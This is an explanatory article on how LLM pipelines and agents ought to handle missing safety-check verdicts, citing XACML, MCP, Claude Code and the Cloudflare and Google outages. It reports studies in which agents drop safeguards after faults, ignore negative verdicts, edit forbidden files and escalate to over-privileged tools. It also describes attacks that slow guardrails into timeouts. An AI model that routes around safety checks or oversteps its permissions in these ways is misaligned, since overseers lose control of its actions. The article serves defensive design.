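Many web servers treat NotApplicable as permission, and OASIS explains how this can expose protected pages. The same web address can be spelled in several ways, for example with some characters replaced by codes. If the rule protecting a page doesn't match one of those spellings, no policy applies and the server serves the page. The gateway validator for `openai/*` failed in much the same way, because it didn't apply to `openai/gpt-4o`, which was registered separately.

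XACML also offers standard methods for combining several decisions into one. The method called *deny-unless-permit* sounds like exactly what the gate needs, and its result is always either Permit or Deny. But it returns Permit if *any* of the decisions is Permit. Another method, *deny-overrides*, returns Deny if any decision is Deny, but it ignores NotApplicable. Suppose that each validator in the example is a separate policy and that the harmful-content check has returned Permit. The result then depends on the personal-data check as follows:

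| Personal-data check | Deny-unless-permit | Deny-overrides | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permit | Permit | Release |
| Deny | **Permit** | Deny | Refuse |
| NotApplicable | **Permit** | **Permit** | Refuse |
| Indeterminate | **Permit** | Indeterminate | Refuse |

In the bold entries, the email would be sent even though the release rule would stop it. Deny-overrides comes close to the release rule, because a deny-biased gate also refuses when the result is Indeterminate, but it still releases the email if no personal-data policy matched. The table assumes that an unfinished check could have returned Deny. If the policy can only permit, deny-overrides ignores the error and returns Permit in that case too.

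A developer can reproduce the release rule in XACML by putting both conditions into one rule, "permit if harmful_content is pass and personal_data is pass", and applying deny-unless-permit to it. If the personal-data value is missing, XACML by default supplies an empty collection. The comparison with "pass" is then false, the rule doesn't apply, and the result is Deny.

The same default is unsafe in a policy that works by exclusion. Suppose the rule is "deny if personal_data is fail" and the results are combined by the opposite method, *permit-unless-deny*. The missing value again makes the comparison false, so the rule doesn't apply, but now the result is Permit. XACML has an option that turns a missing value into Indeterminate, but it doesn't help here because permit-unless-deny permits everything except an explicit Deny. So a developer can detect a missing value correctly and still lose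 that information when combining the results.

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor that no longer depends on the XML data format, keeps the four decisions and deny-unless-permit.

### Two kinds of absence in Claude Code

The difference between NotApplicable and Indeterminate has a close parallel in Claude Code's auto mode, where the agent works without asking the user to approve each step. File reads and edits in the user's working directory mostly go ahead without review, while a classifier checks most other actions before they run. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation describes an arrangement in which Anthropic's server, or a cloud provider's, runs these checks as part of the session's ordinary requests to the model. Under this arrangement, two different things can be absent.

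The server may not review the session. It may report this, or it may complete a response without any review results. This usually happens because the platform, region or credential doesn't have server-side checks yet, or because a gateway between the user and the server strips out the review request or its results. Claude Code then falls back to calling a classifier itself.

The server may also review the session but give no verdict on a particular action. The response may end before the results arrive, or the results may arrive in a form Claude Code can't read. On a direct connection to Anthropic, the server's check may time out. In all these cases Claude Code denies the action, and it can stop the turn after ten such responses in a row.

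A session without server review should be treated differently from a single action without a verdict. The session lacks a validator, but nothing suggests that any particular action is suspect. Another validator can do the job, and denying everything would make auto mode useless on a platform that hasn't received the new feature. When one action has no verdict, a check that should have worked has failed for unknown reasons. The action itself may have caused the failure, just as harmful text caused some of the moderation models described earlier to produce a refusal instead of a verdict.

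The second classifier must also give a verdict before the fallback releases anything. If its reply doesn't parse, or a separate safety check refuses the request, Claude Code blocks the action. XACML allows the same arrangement, since a deny-biased enforcement point may consult another source of decisions as long as it grants access only on a Permit.

A gateway that removes the review results from a completed response triggers the fallback, while one that cuts the response short triggers a denial, though the two can look alike from outside. Someone who controlled the gateway could therefore influence which classifier judged the actions. This is a much smaller weakness than having no check, but it would matter if the fallback classifier were easier to fool.

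Claude Code does not always fail closed. When the agent delegates work to a subagent and the classifier is unavailable to review the finished work, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

The customer-reply pipeline could make the same distinction. If the company's usual personal-data service doesn't operate in some country, the required list for that country can specify a different validator, but it must still include a personal-data check. If the usual service times out on one email, the gate blocks that email.

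### Safe defaults for undeclared properties

Besides the result of a check, a pipeline may also lack basic facts about a tool, such as whether it can delete files, because the tool's developer never declared them. MCP deals with this through *tool annotations*, optional descriptions supplied by the server that offers the tool. They aren't safety annotations in the sense used here, since no validator has checked anything, but the protocol still has to define what their absence means.

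The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, set out plans for its successor in August. Its schema defines four true-or-false hints:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
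| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true |

If a tool has no annotations, a client should assume that it makes changes, possibly destructive ones, that repeating a call may have further effects, and that it reaches the outside world. A client that asks for confirmation before destructive actions will therefore ask before using the tool.

The cautious value is true for `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` and false for the other two hints. A program that treats every absent hint as false, as happens with a plain Boolean field in Go, therefore gets the first two wrong. No single default is safe for every property, so a designer has to decide for each one which mistake would be worse.

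These defaults protect against a developer who forgot to declare something, but not against one who lies. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a server can describe a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Under the specification, clients should not base decisions about using a tool on hints from servers they don't trust. Many servers supply no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. The maintainers recommend relying on deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network restrictions, for real guarantees. The same reasoning supports writing a release gate as ordinary code.

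Software in between can also cancel the protocol's cautious defaults. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, from a library of tools for scientific research, sets `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false unless a developer specifies otherwise, which is the reverse of the specification. This makes some sense because many of the library's tools only query databases, the reason given in a code comment. But if somebody adds a tool that deletes records and forgets to set the hints, and the library passes its own defaults on, the client receives an explicit statement that the tool is read-only. The protocol's defaults apply only when hints are missing, so the client doesn't use them.

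MCP has permissive defaults for some missing fields. If a tool returns a result without the field `isError`, the client treats the call as successful. If the field `resultType` is absent, the client must treat the result as complete, so that older servers continue to work. These defaults are reasonable for a weather lookup, but a company might well run its personal-data validator as an MCP tool, and a faulty validator could then return an empty result that the protocol counts as a success. The release gate therefore has to check the result for the word "pass", because a successful call shows only that the tool replied.

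## What happens when the agent itself decides how to continue after a failed check?

The agent may well finish the task without the check. In the customer-reply pipeline, fixed code determines what follows a missing annotation, so a developer can see from the code where the draft will go. An agent instead chooses its own next steps. When a step fails, the agent makes a new plan, which may reach the same goal without the check.

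Suppose the company replaces the pipeline with an agent that can look up refunds, run the personal-data check, send emails and post comments on a customer's support ticket. The check times out. The agent could try again, use a different checker or pass the case to a colleague. It could also post the unchecked reply as a ticket comment, which the customer can read even though it might contain another customer's address.

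Developers want agents to work around failures because outside services often fail. But a safety check can also fail, and an agent may work around it just as it would a broken search tool.

### What agents did when a safeguard failed

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, measured how often this happens. They wrote twelve task templates, four for each of three kinds of work, and each kind had a safeguard that had to come first:

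- back up a file before changing it;
- scan a document before uploading it;
- validate access before querying a database.

Seven models attempted every task under three conditions, for a total of 756 runs: with no injected faults, with faults injected at random, and with faults targeted at the safeguard. Ma and colleagues judged whether a run had kept its protection by checking the files, the uploads that arrived and the queries that ran, and ignored what the agent said it had done.

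| | No faults | Random faults | Targeted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Lost protection at any point | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Lost protection after a fault | n/a | 9 (3.6%) | 41 (16.5%) |

The agent still completed the requested task in 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault. A developer who measured only task completion would have counted all 39 as successes.

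More surprisingly, the table also shows that agents went without the safeguard in about a third of runs even when nothing had gone wrong with it. Excluding losses that followed a fault, about 84, 83 and 82 runs lost their protection in the three conditions, and faults added to those numbers. In the clearest case, GPT-4.1 mini skipped the safeguard from the start in 25 of its 36 targeted runs, which is the only reason it never dropped one after a fault. It completed none of the 36 with protection in place. DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36.

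The 16.5% is a share of all targeted runs, including those in which the agent never encountered the fault. The risk can be much higher once a safeguard has failed. In one condition of a follow-up study, Qwen Plus encountered the fault in 11 of 36 runs and lost its protection in all 11. It went straight to the sensitive operation in four of those runs and inspected or prepared something first in the other seven.

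The follow-up used four of the models and 1,296 runs. Every loss after a fault came from a new response the model wrote after receiving the error, not from tool calls it had already requested. The agents therefore dropped the safeguard while replanning. Repeated failures made this more likely for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lost protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once and in 20 of 36 when it failed up to three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

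### Why telling the agent is not enough

Ma and colleagues tried to give the agent clearer information about the failure by changing how they described it, but the wording made almost no difference. Agents lost protection in 43 of 143 runs when it was called a failure, 44 of 143 when it was called an incomplete result and 48 of 142 when it was called an unknown result.

Agents also received signed evidence of whether the safeguard had worked, along with a tool to verify the signature. This helped DeepSeek Flash, whose losses fell from 6 of 36 runs to none when the reported result was unknown, but it didn't help GPT-4o mini. In 68 runs, an agent received an authentic negative verdict and still continued with the unprotected operation. These agents had a readable and correct annotation, but nothing required them to act on it.

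Several of the models in that study are old or small, but newer ones may not behave better. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro on coding tasks that required a change to a file the agent had no permission to edit. The models got around the restriction in 87% to 94% of runs, often describing it as a fault to repair. After the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, two of the models stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 runs. These rates don't carry over directly to failed safety checks, because the tests used a locked file and another model simulated the tools' replies. They do suggest that a written rule works well for some current models and only partly for others.

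Failures can also push agents towards more powerful tools. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave agents 544 tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had broader permissions than necessary. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 cases, but did so in 13 more after trying one limited tool and in another 35 after trying two. The failures were temporary, such as connection errors, and gave the agent no reason to think it needed more permissions. In tests on three small Qwen models, a prompt that told the agent to prefer limited tools helped, but it helped less once those tools had failed.

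Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks with each tool's level of access shown in its description. This reduced unnecessary use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models it mainly delayed the switch to broad tools until the agent had tried all the limited ones. An agent whose safety check keeps timing out is in much the same position, so showing access levels is least effective when the pipeline would depend on it.

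### Detecting a problem and acting on it

Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, separates two probabilities that safety tests usually merge. The first, *p_d*, is the probability that a check detects a harmful step in an agent's plan. The second, *p_e*, is the probability that the program stops the agent once the check has detected it. If a harmful step succeeds unless both happen, then for a single check

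```
P(harmful step succeeds) = 1 − p_d × p_e
```

If a program never acts on the result of a check, every harmful step succeeds, whether the check detects 90% or 99% of them. More generally, each additional percentage point of detection prevents only *p_e* percentage points of harm, so a developer should make sure that the program acts on its checks before improving them.

To test this, Wang used agents that write a plan, criticise it and revise it. Each attacked plan contained a harmful step, which the test put back after every revision. In one version the program only logged the safety flags, and in the other it stopped the agent at the first flag. Both versions used the same model to criticise the plans. Harmful steps succeeded in 48.3% of runs when the flags were only logged and in 10.8% when they stopped the agent. In 250 runs with harmless plans, flags stopped the agent four times (1.6%),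 each time because the plan contained cautious wording such as a reminder to verify the user's permission.

This is good evidence that making the flags binding matters, since little else differed between the two versions. It is much weaker evidence for some of Wang's other claims. The paper reports that *p_e* is close to zero by default, but the advisory version never acts on a flag, so the design of that version fixed the value in advance.

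The formula also fits the results poorly. It predicts that nearly all harmful steps should succeed when flags are advisory, but fewer than half did. Wang attributes the difference to agents that stopped by themselves or abandoned the task, which would mean that much of the protection came from something the formula leaves out. With binding flags and Wang's estimate of 71% detection, the formula predicts that at least 29% of harmful steps should succeed. The observed rate of 10.8% contradicts that minimum, though Wang counts it as confirmation. The most likely explanation is that the formula describes one round of criticism, while the agents went through several, so the check had more than one chance to catch a harmful step.

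Wang read the code of AutoGen 0.2.38 and LangChain 0.2.16, old versions of two toolkits for building agents, and found no built-in setting that stops an agent on a safety flag, though developers could add one. Wang then ran experiments on loops written to imitate the toolkits. Making the flags binding reduced harmful steps from 74% to 24% in the AutoGen imitation and from 83% to 31% in the LangChain one. These simulations show what happens when flags are only advisory, but not how many companies run agents that way. They also don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed, because they assume the attacker can already write to the agent's plan.

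A binding flag also has no effect if the program can't read it. On AgentDojo, a separate set of test tasks, harmful steps still succeeded in 47.3% of Grok-4's runs with binding flags. Grok-4's criticism seldom contained a flag that the program recognised, and the program let plans without one continue. This is the fail-open error described earlier. A gate that required an explicit pass would have stopped every plan with an unreadable verdict, but also harmless plans that Grok-4 criticised in the same vague way.

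As a remedy, Wang proposes a small model trained to read vague criticism and answer either HALT or CONTINUE. In tests on artificial examples, the rate of harmful plans getting through fell from 15.0% with keyword rules to 0.71% with the model. However, if the small model gives an unrecognised answer, the program treats it as CONTINUE. Wang calls this fallback conservative, but the conservative choice for a safety check would be HALT.

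Binding checks can help even when there is no attacker. *EviACT* (2026) describes an agent that repairs software bugs, with checks such as whether the repaired program compiles. With the same model, prompts and budget, the agent fixed 81.0% of 300 bugs when a failed check stopped it from moving on, and 72.7% when it only received the result as feedback. Enforcing the checks did not reduce the number of completed tasks here, because the checks improved the work itself.

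### How ARGUS keeps a requirement in force

Ma and colleagues built ARGUS, a system that lets an agent change its plan but not the safety requirements. It applies the idea of a release gate to every sensitive operation the agent can perform.

ARGUS keeps the requirements, called *obligations*, in a list outside the agent's control. Each obligation is attached to an effect, not to a particular tool or sequence of steps. For instance, any upload needs a successful scan and a valid authorisation, whichever tool performs it. If the scanner fails, the scan is still required, even if the agent switches to a second upload tool. In the support ticket example, the obligation would be that nothing reaches a customer without a personal-data check, which would cover the comment as well as the email.

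Evidence counts only for the exact item the safeguard examined, as with the hashed annotations described earlier. For an upload, ARGUS ties the scan to the user, the file's location and contents, and the destination. If an edit makes the scan stale, ARGUS keeps any unrelated evidence that is still valid.

Calling a safeguard tool does not count as evidence by itself. For a file change, ARGUS checks for a separate, identical copy of the original, whichever tool made it, so an agent whose backup service is down can use an ordinary copy command. The agent must copy the file before editing it, because a copy made afterwards preserves only the changed version. A rule that only checked for a backup file would accept either order.

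An agent can submit a new plan for approval before carrying it out. ARGUS tries file and upload plans on copies of the files, so the rehearsal has no real effects and creates no real evidence. If every step meets its obligations, the agent receives a single-use approval. ARGUS still checks the obligations again immediately before each operation takes effect, because the file or the user's permissions may have changed.

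This last check matters most when permission can be withdrawn. Ma and colleagues scripted 448 cases involving files, uploads, databases and payments. In 112 of them, by the time of the final operation, the permission had changed or the service that confirms it was unavailable. ARGUS rejected all of these, while a version that relied on the permissions from the start of the session rejected none. In one payment case, a fee rose from 20 to 21. The new fee was within the allowed limit, but the payment needed a new approval because the old one covered a different amount.

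The final check also has to consider the evidence as a whole. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes how a program that examines each piece of evidence separately can combine an approval of one version with current facts about the next. Both are genuine, but nobody approved the combination. This could happen with a customer email if a colleague approved the second draft and the personal-data validator passed the third.

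*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, with a mathematical proof that the program applies its written rules correctly. It also avoids the problem described earlier for the access-control standard XACML, where a missing value can lead to permission being granted. LEANGUARD treats missing data as an error, and an error anywhere in the relevant rules blocks the action.

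Ma and colleagues tested enforcement in 864 new runs with four models. Of the 288 runs without a defence, 97 lost their protection, compared with none of the 576 runs with ARGUS. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly built gate should produce this result, so it shows that the gate worked in the test environment, but not that it would cover everything in a real company.

Like any release gate, ARGUS protects only the operations that pass through it, and an agent with shell commands or a web browser may find a way around it. *CONTINUITY* (2026) therefore recommends testing which effects an agent can reach, including through its recovery routes, instead of only checking a list of registered tools. In the customer-service example, a developer would look for every way text could reach a customer and probably find the ticket comments.

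### Blocking alone and blocking with help

A gate stops the unprotected operation but doesn't finish the task. Ma and colleagues therefore compared two versions of ARGUS. In one, the agent received only a notice that ARGUS had blocked the operation. In the other, it also received trusted feedback on how to meet the missing requirement. The agent had the same tools in both versions, and it was possible to finish the task while meeting the requirement.

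When the safeguard service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with help. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly everything with blocking alone, so help could add little, and Qwen Plus improved only slightly. The gain for DeepSeek Flash is reasonably secure despite the small number of runs per model, but the confidence interval for GPT-4o mini's larger gain reaches zero.

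In one database task, the agent without a defence ran its query although the access check was incomplete. Blocking stopped the query but left the task unfinished. With help, the agent used an equivalent check and a restricted view of the data, and completed the task safely. Rehearsing plans probably contributed little to such results, since agents carried out only 21 approved plans in the whole experiment. Most of the benefit seems to have come from telling the agent what was missing.

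The effect was smaller in Sankar and colleagues' tests of customer-service agents. When refusals included the broken rule and a hint, five Qwen models made 719 blocked calls, compared with 983 after bare refusals. They later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% after bare refusals. Some refused actions, such as changing someone else's order, were never permissible, so a completion rate near 100% would indicate a problem. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

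*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and names a specific permitted step, such as checking a trip's distance before booking it. In its experiments, agents whose guards only blocked calls often repeated the same forbidden call. On a set of retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini followed the rules and completed the task in all five attempts for 40% of tasks with the system, compared with 21% without any guard. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the advice from that of blocking.

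Advice works only if the block was justified. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tracked what agents did after a guard called AttriGuard stopped them. In 12 of 13 cases where the guard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent later carried out the authorised one. In the nine cases where it wrongly blocked an authorised action, the agent never completed that action. These numbers are small, but they fit the obvious explanation that an agent can't find a better action if its first one was already correct.

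Badly worded advice can also make an agent give up. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), some agents received detailed guidance after a fault and others received a neutral message. In every case where GPT-4o mini did worse with the guidance, it made no further tool calls, although it still had six tools available. The guidance included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any required step remained blocked, and the model may have applied it too early. For the customer emails, a safer refusal message would first name the missing personal-data check and the other checker the agent may use, and mention handing the case to a colleague only if that checker fails too.

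## When does failing closed do more harm than good?

Failing closed does more harm than good when blocking outputs harms people more than releasing them unchecked would have. This can easily happen, because most outputs are harmless and a gate that receives no verdicts blocks them all. If the personal-data validator in the customer-reply example is down for a morning, the gate may hold back hundreds of harmless emails to stop one or two that contain somebody else's address.

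### The case for failing open

A gate that fails closed can pass output only when all its validators are available. Suppose it needs two outside validators that fail independently, each available 99.5% of the time. Both are then available 99.0% of the time, so the pipeline sends nothing for about seven hours in a 30-day month. Each additional validator with the same availability adds more than three hours of downtime.

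Some users can't wait that long. A customer asking about a refund can probably wait until the afternoon, but one asking how to stop a fraudulent payment may lose money by then. People in trouble may also be blocked more often than other users. Guard models sometimes wrote a refusal instead of a verdict in the moderation tests described earlier, and alarming text seems more likely to cause this. Someone asking a health service about a possible overdose could therefore get no answer, while someone asking about opening hours gets one.

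The most serious objection is that people switch off a check that keeps interrupting their work. Wang and colleagues describe a mild version of this in their review of 21 agent systems in production. Users tire of approval requests and click "always allow", which widens the agent's permissions, and none of the systems offered a principled way to narrow them again.

A more drastic version occurred in November 2025 during an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites. Some customers moved their sites off the service to keep them online. Aaron Turner of IANS Research estimated that several high-profile sites bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours (Krebs on Security, 2025). The fault was in one module, but these sites gave up all of Cloudflare's filtering.

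### The break-even rule

Whether to refuse an unchecked output depends on three quantities. Let *h* be the probability that the output is harmful, *H* the cost of the harm if the output goes out, and *C* the cost of refusing an output that was harmless. Releasing the output has an expected cost of *hH*. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *h*)*C*, because the refusal is needless only if the output was harmless. The pipeline should refuse when

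```
hH > (1 − h)C,   which is the same as   h > C / (H + C)
```

The right-hand side of the second form is the break-even probability. If a leak does 99 times as much harm as a needless refusal, the pipeline should refuse whenever more than one output in 100 is harmful.

For the customer emails, suppose one draft in 500 contains another customer's personal data and such a leak costs $5,000. The expected cost of sending a draft is then $10. Holding back a routine reply costs $4 in staff time and annoyance, and holding back an urgent one costs $50. With these invented figures, it is better to hold back routine replies and send urgent ones, so the decision can differ within one pipeline.

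| | Routine reply | Urgent reply |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of releasing it unchecked | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Expected cost of refusing it | $3.99 | $49.90 |
| Break-even probability of harm | 0.08% (1 in 1,251) | 0.99% (1 in 101) |
| Cheaper choice | Refuse | Release |

If an outage affects 1,000 routine replies, releasing them all would cause two leaks on average, at a cost of $10,000, while refusing them all would cost about $4,000. For urgent replies, refusing is cheaper only if a leak costs more than about $25,000.

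A company can estimate *h* from its own records by counting the drafts the validator rejects on an ordinary day, then correcting for false rejections and false acceptances. *H* is much harder to estimate, and a company may count only the fine it expects, even though most of the harm falls on the person whose address leaked. That person also gains nothing from the other customer's quick reply, so low total harm doesn't by itself make the tradeoff fair.

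The rule also assumes that harms can be traded against each other. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when an LLM system should call in a person, calls for oversight when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks or when it is necessary to satisfy a constraint. If the law requires a check, for instance, the pipeline has to refuse without it, even if the calculation favors proceeding.

The harm from refusing emails may also grow with the length of the outage. The first ten emails in a colleague's queue are a nuisance, but the thousandth may wait until the next day. If staff respond by disabling the check, that does far more harm than the delay. Suppose the company sends 20,000 emails a month, and failing closed during the outage prevents two leaks. If a frustrated manager then switches the check off for a month, about 40 harmful drafts can go out, so even a 5% chance of that happening would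 cancel the benefit.

### When an attacker chooses the moment

The calculation used the average share of harmful drafts, which is appropriate if checks fail at random. If somebody can make a check fail, or wait until one does, the unchecked drafts are no longer typical, so the average is the wrong figure to use.

Suppose that 100 of the month's 20,000 checks time out by accident. On average, 0.2 of those drafts are harmful. An attacker then causes ten more timeouts, each on a request that tricks the model into revealing another customer's address. Of the 110 unchecked drafts, 10.2 are now harmful, or 9.3%. At that rate, releasing an unchecked draft has an expected cost of about $464, so the pipeline should refuse even the urgent ones. A manager who looked only at the average across all the company's emails would see little reason to change the policy, because that figure rises only from 0.20%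 to 0.25%.

Attackers can exploit a failure they didn't cause. Turner suggested to Krebs on Security that criminals watching an online shop would notice from its public address records that it had left Cloudflare, and would start new attacks while that protection was gone. One company Turner advised had a huge increase in log entries during the outage and had not yet worked out how many were malicious. Turner's suggestion is an expert's expectation rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason to treat an announced outage as more dangerous than a brief, unannounced one.

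Attackers can also cause the failure. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails in which a language model reviews each of an agent's actions. They showed that hostile content in the material an agent reads can make these reviews take up to 148 times as long, and one review took more than 12 minutes.

In a test with ten shopping tasks, the average review rose from 1.3 to 35 seconds. Zhou and colleagues then added a 30-second timeout and compared two policies:

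- When a timeout blocked the action, the guardrail blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks, compared with five when there was no attack.
- When a timeout allowed the action, the agent completed six tasks. In one of them it submitted a payment that the guardrail had not reviewed.

With only ten tasks, the differences in completion could be due to chance. The payment was part of the assigned task, so the test didn't show a theft, but a fraudulent payment could have gone through the same gap. In a separate multi-agent experiment, a guardrail that had used up its allowance of text passed malicious content it would normally block.

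Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whether the guardrail fails open or closed. Both policies give the attacker something, but blocking a purchase will usually do less harm than letting a payment through unreviewed. The developer can then try to limit the disruption from blocking. When several agents shared one guardrail, an attack on one agent reduced the whole system's throughput by 23.3% and made the other agents wait about two minutes. Giving each agent or customer a separate share of the validator's capacity should confine most of that damage to the agent under attack.

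More capable guard models did not solve the problem and could take even longer. A guard trained to give very short verdicts slowed down badly only when the researchers also interfered with how it generated text, so it could be a useful backup for a slower model that reasons at length.

### Two outages that began with a check

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 started in its bot-detection module. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a request normally gets a score from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). Customers can write rules that block requests with low scores. A score of zero means "not computed".

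Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions, which put duplicate entries into a file listing the traits its bot detector uses. The file normally contained about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most the software could load. Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer one crashed and showed visitors an error page, while the older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero.

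A rule that blocks scores below 30, for example, also blocks zero. Cloudflare therefore expected that customers with bot-blocking rules had turned away many real visitors, though it published no count. Customers whose rules didn't use the score were unaffected. Unlike the coding errors described earlier, which treated a missing verdict as a pass, these rules treated it as a fail, but only because low scores meant "bot". If high scores had meant "bot", the same zero would have let every bot in. A separate "not computed" state would let each customer decide how to handle requests without a score.

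Websites went offline when Cloudflare's bot detector failed, though nobody at the company had decided that they should. Cloudflare wrote in *Code Orange* (2025), its December repair plan, that the software should have let the traffic through with a default classification. In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had completed the work. If a new configuration is unreadable, the software now keeps using the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If there is no earlier configuration to use, the bot detector fails open. For other products, Cloudflare chose between failing open and failing closed according to whether reduced service was better than none.

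The November outage shows why that choice should differ between products. Cloudflare's Access product, which controls who can log in to a company's internal applications, returned an error page whenever a login failed and let none of those users through. Its email filter lost one source of information about senders but kept running with less accurate spam detection, and Cloudflare found no serious effects. Letting people in without a login check would have been reckless, but stopping all email because spam detection was slightly worse would have been excessive.

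Google's outage on 12 June 2025 also began with a check, in this case on *quotas*, the limits on how much each customer may use. Google (2025) reports that its systems rejected requests around the world for three hours. Most regions recovered within two hours, after engineers bypassed the faulty check. Ventrata, a customer whose online checkout the outage disrupted, reproduces Google's full report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

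The sequence was:

1. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control, a program that decides whether to accept each request. Nothing during the rollout triggered the new code.
2. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds.
3. The new code read the blank fields, had no way to handle them, and crashed. Service Control restarted and crashed again.
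4. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within 40 minutes they had switched off the new check everywhere.
5. In one large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they needed. Recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that it could still accept requests if one check failed. This makes sense for quotas, since the main risk is that some customers use more than their share for an hour. But Service Control also checks whether requests are authorised, and failing open there could expose customers' data. The published remedy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of check.

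Several of these lessons apply to LLM pipelines. If 1,000 held emails all reach the personal-data validator the moment it comes back, they may bring it down again, so the pipeline should send them gradually and with random delays, as Google plans to do for its restarts. Failing stale is also useful, but only for a validator's settings. The validator can check today's draft with last week's working rules, but it can't reuse last week's verdict, because that was about a different email. The release gate must also list the older policy as acceptable, or it will treat the resulting annotations as stale.

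The decision to fail open transfers much less well. Missed bots and exceeded quotas are common but usually do little harm, and a website often has its own login and payment checks behind Cloudflare. In the break-even rule, *h* may be high but *H* is small. For the customer emails, *h* is low because few drafts contain personal data, but *H* is large because a leak does serious harm, nothing checks the email after the gate, and nobody can take it back.

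### Options between refusing and releasing

A pipeline with no verdict doesn't have to choose only between sending the draft and dropping it. The simplest alternative is a second validator, like the fallback classifier in Claude Code. Suppose the company's backup is a cheaper check that catches 80% of the harmful drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless ones. With the earlier figures for a routine reply, the expected cost per email is

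```
0.002 × 0.20 × $5,000  +  0.998 × 0.05 × $4  =  $2.20
```

This is less than the $3.99 for refusing and the $10 for releasing unchecked. A pass from the backup lowers the probability of harm from 0.2% to about 0.04%, which is below the break-even point of 0.08%. So even a fairly weak validator can be good enough to keep the service running, as long as an attacker hasn't learned which drafts it misses.

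The backup should not depend on the same supplier as the main validator. Google's June 2025 outage affected its interface for Gemini models, as well as storage, databases and monitoring, according to the company's own list. A company that ran both validators on Gemini models might have lost both at once, and possibly also the monitoring that would have alerted it to the failure.

The pipeline can also continue with reduced functionality. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a large customer-facing assistant with this kind of fallback. If its planning component exceeds its limit, makes an invalid tool call or receives contradictory information, the assistant gives cautious answers based on information it already has. The fallback can't invent actions or bypass the assistant's safety rules. The assistant also records whether the cause was a technical failure,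 such as a timeout, or a policy failure, such as having no permitted action, because different teams fix them.

For the customer emails, the safest reduced service is a message that a person wrote and approved in advance. It could acknowledge the request, say that a colleague will reply, and give a telephone number for urgent problems. The gate can release it without a personal-data check because it contains no text from the model and no customer records. The customer with the fraudulent payment can call that number, although the message doesn't answer their question.

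A robot needs such exceptions even more, because halting its program partway through a movement may be dangerous. The robot gate in *AuthGuard-R* fails closed for ordinary actions, but a separate policy can authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Each is allowed only under narrow conditions. Even if the gate crashes, the robot's controller must not carry out the language model's raw instructions.

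The conditions on emergency actions matter because an attacker can fake an emergency. In an early test of *AuthGuard-R*, the gate let the robot return to base even though its battery wasn't low, because nobody had written the battery condition into the policy. Even stopping can do harm if false warnings keep a hospital robot from delivering medicine. In later trials, the gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that two language models proposed. But the gate was working throughout those trials, so they provide little evidence about how well the emergency actions would work after a crash.

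Another option is to hold drafts for human review. This works well for a few emails, but one person checking 40 drafts an hour would need 25 hours to get through 1,000. Rushed reviewers may also stop reading carefully. Wang and colleagues compare agents' approval requests to browser security warnings, citing evidence that users clicked through more than 90% of some warnings without reading them. The queue should therefore put urgent requests first and leave the rest for the validator to check when it recovers. Staff must also be able to reach the queue during the outage. In November 2025, Cloudflare's security systems blocked some employees from using the tools they needed for repairs, and the company has since built backup access to 18 important services.

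Most companies will need several of these options, with the choice depending on what the output can do. A policy for the customer-service system might look like this:

| Output | What happens without a personal-data verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for a colleague who can already see the customer's record | Release, marked as unchecked | A leak is unlikely to reveal anything new |
| Routine reply to a customer | Try the backup validator, then hold | A delay costs little |
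| Urgent reply to a customer | Send the prewritten message, try the backup, then go to the front of the human queue | A delay is costly, but so is a leak |
| Email to thousands of customers | Hold until the main validator works | One mistake would reach everybody |

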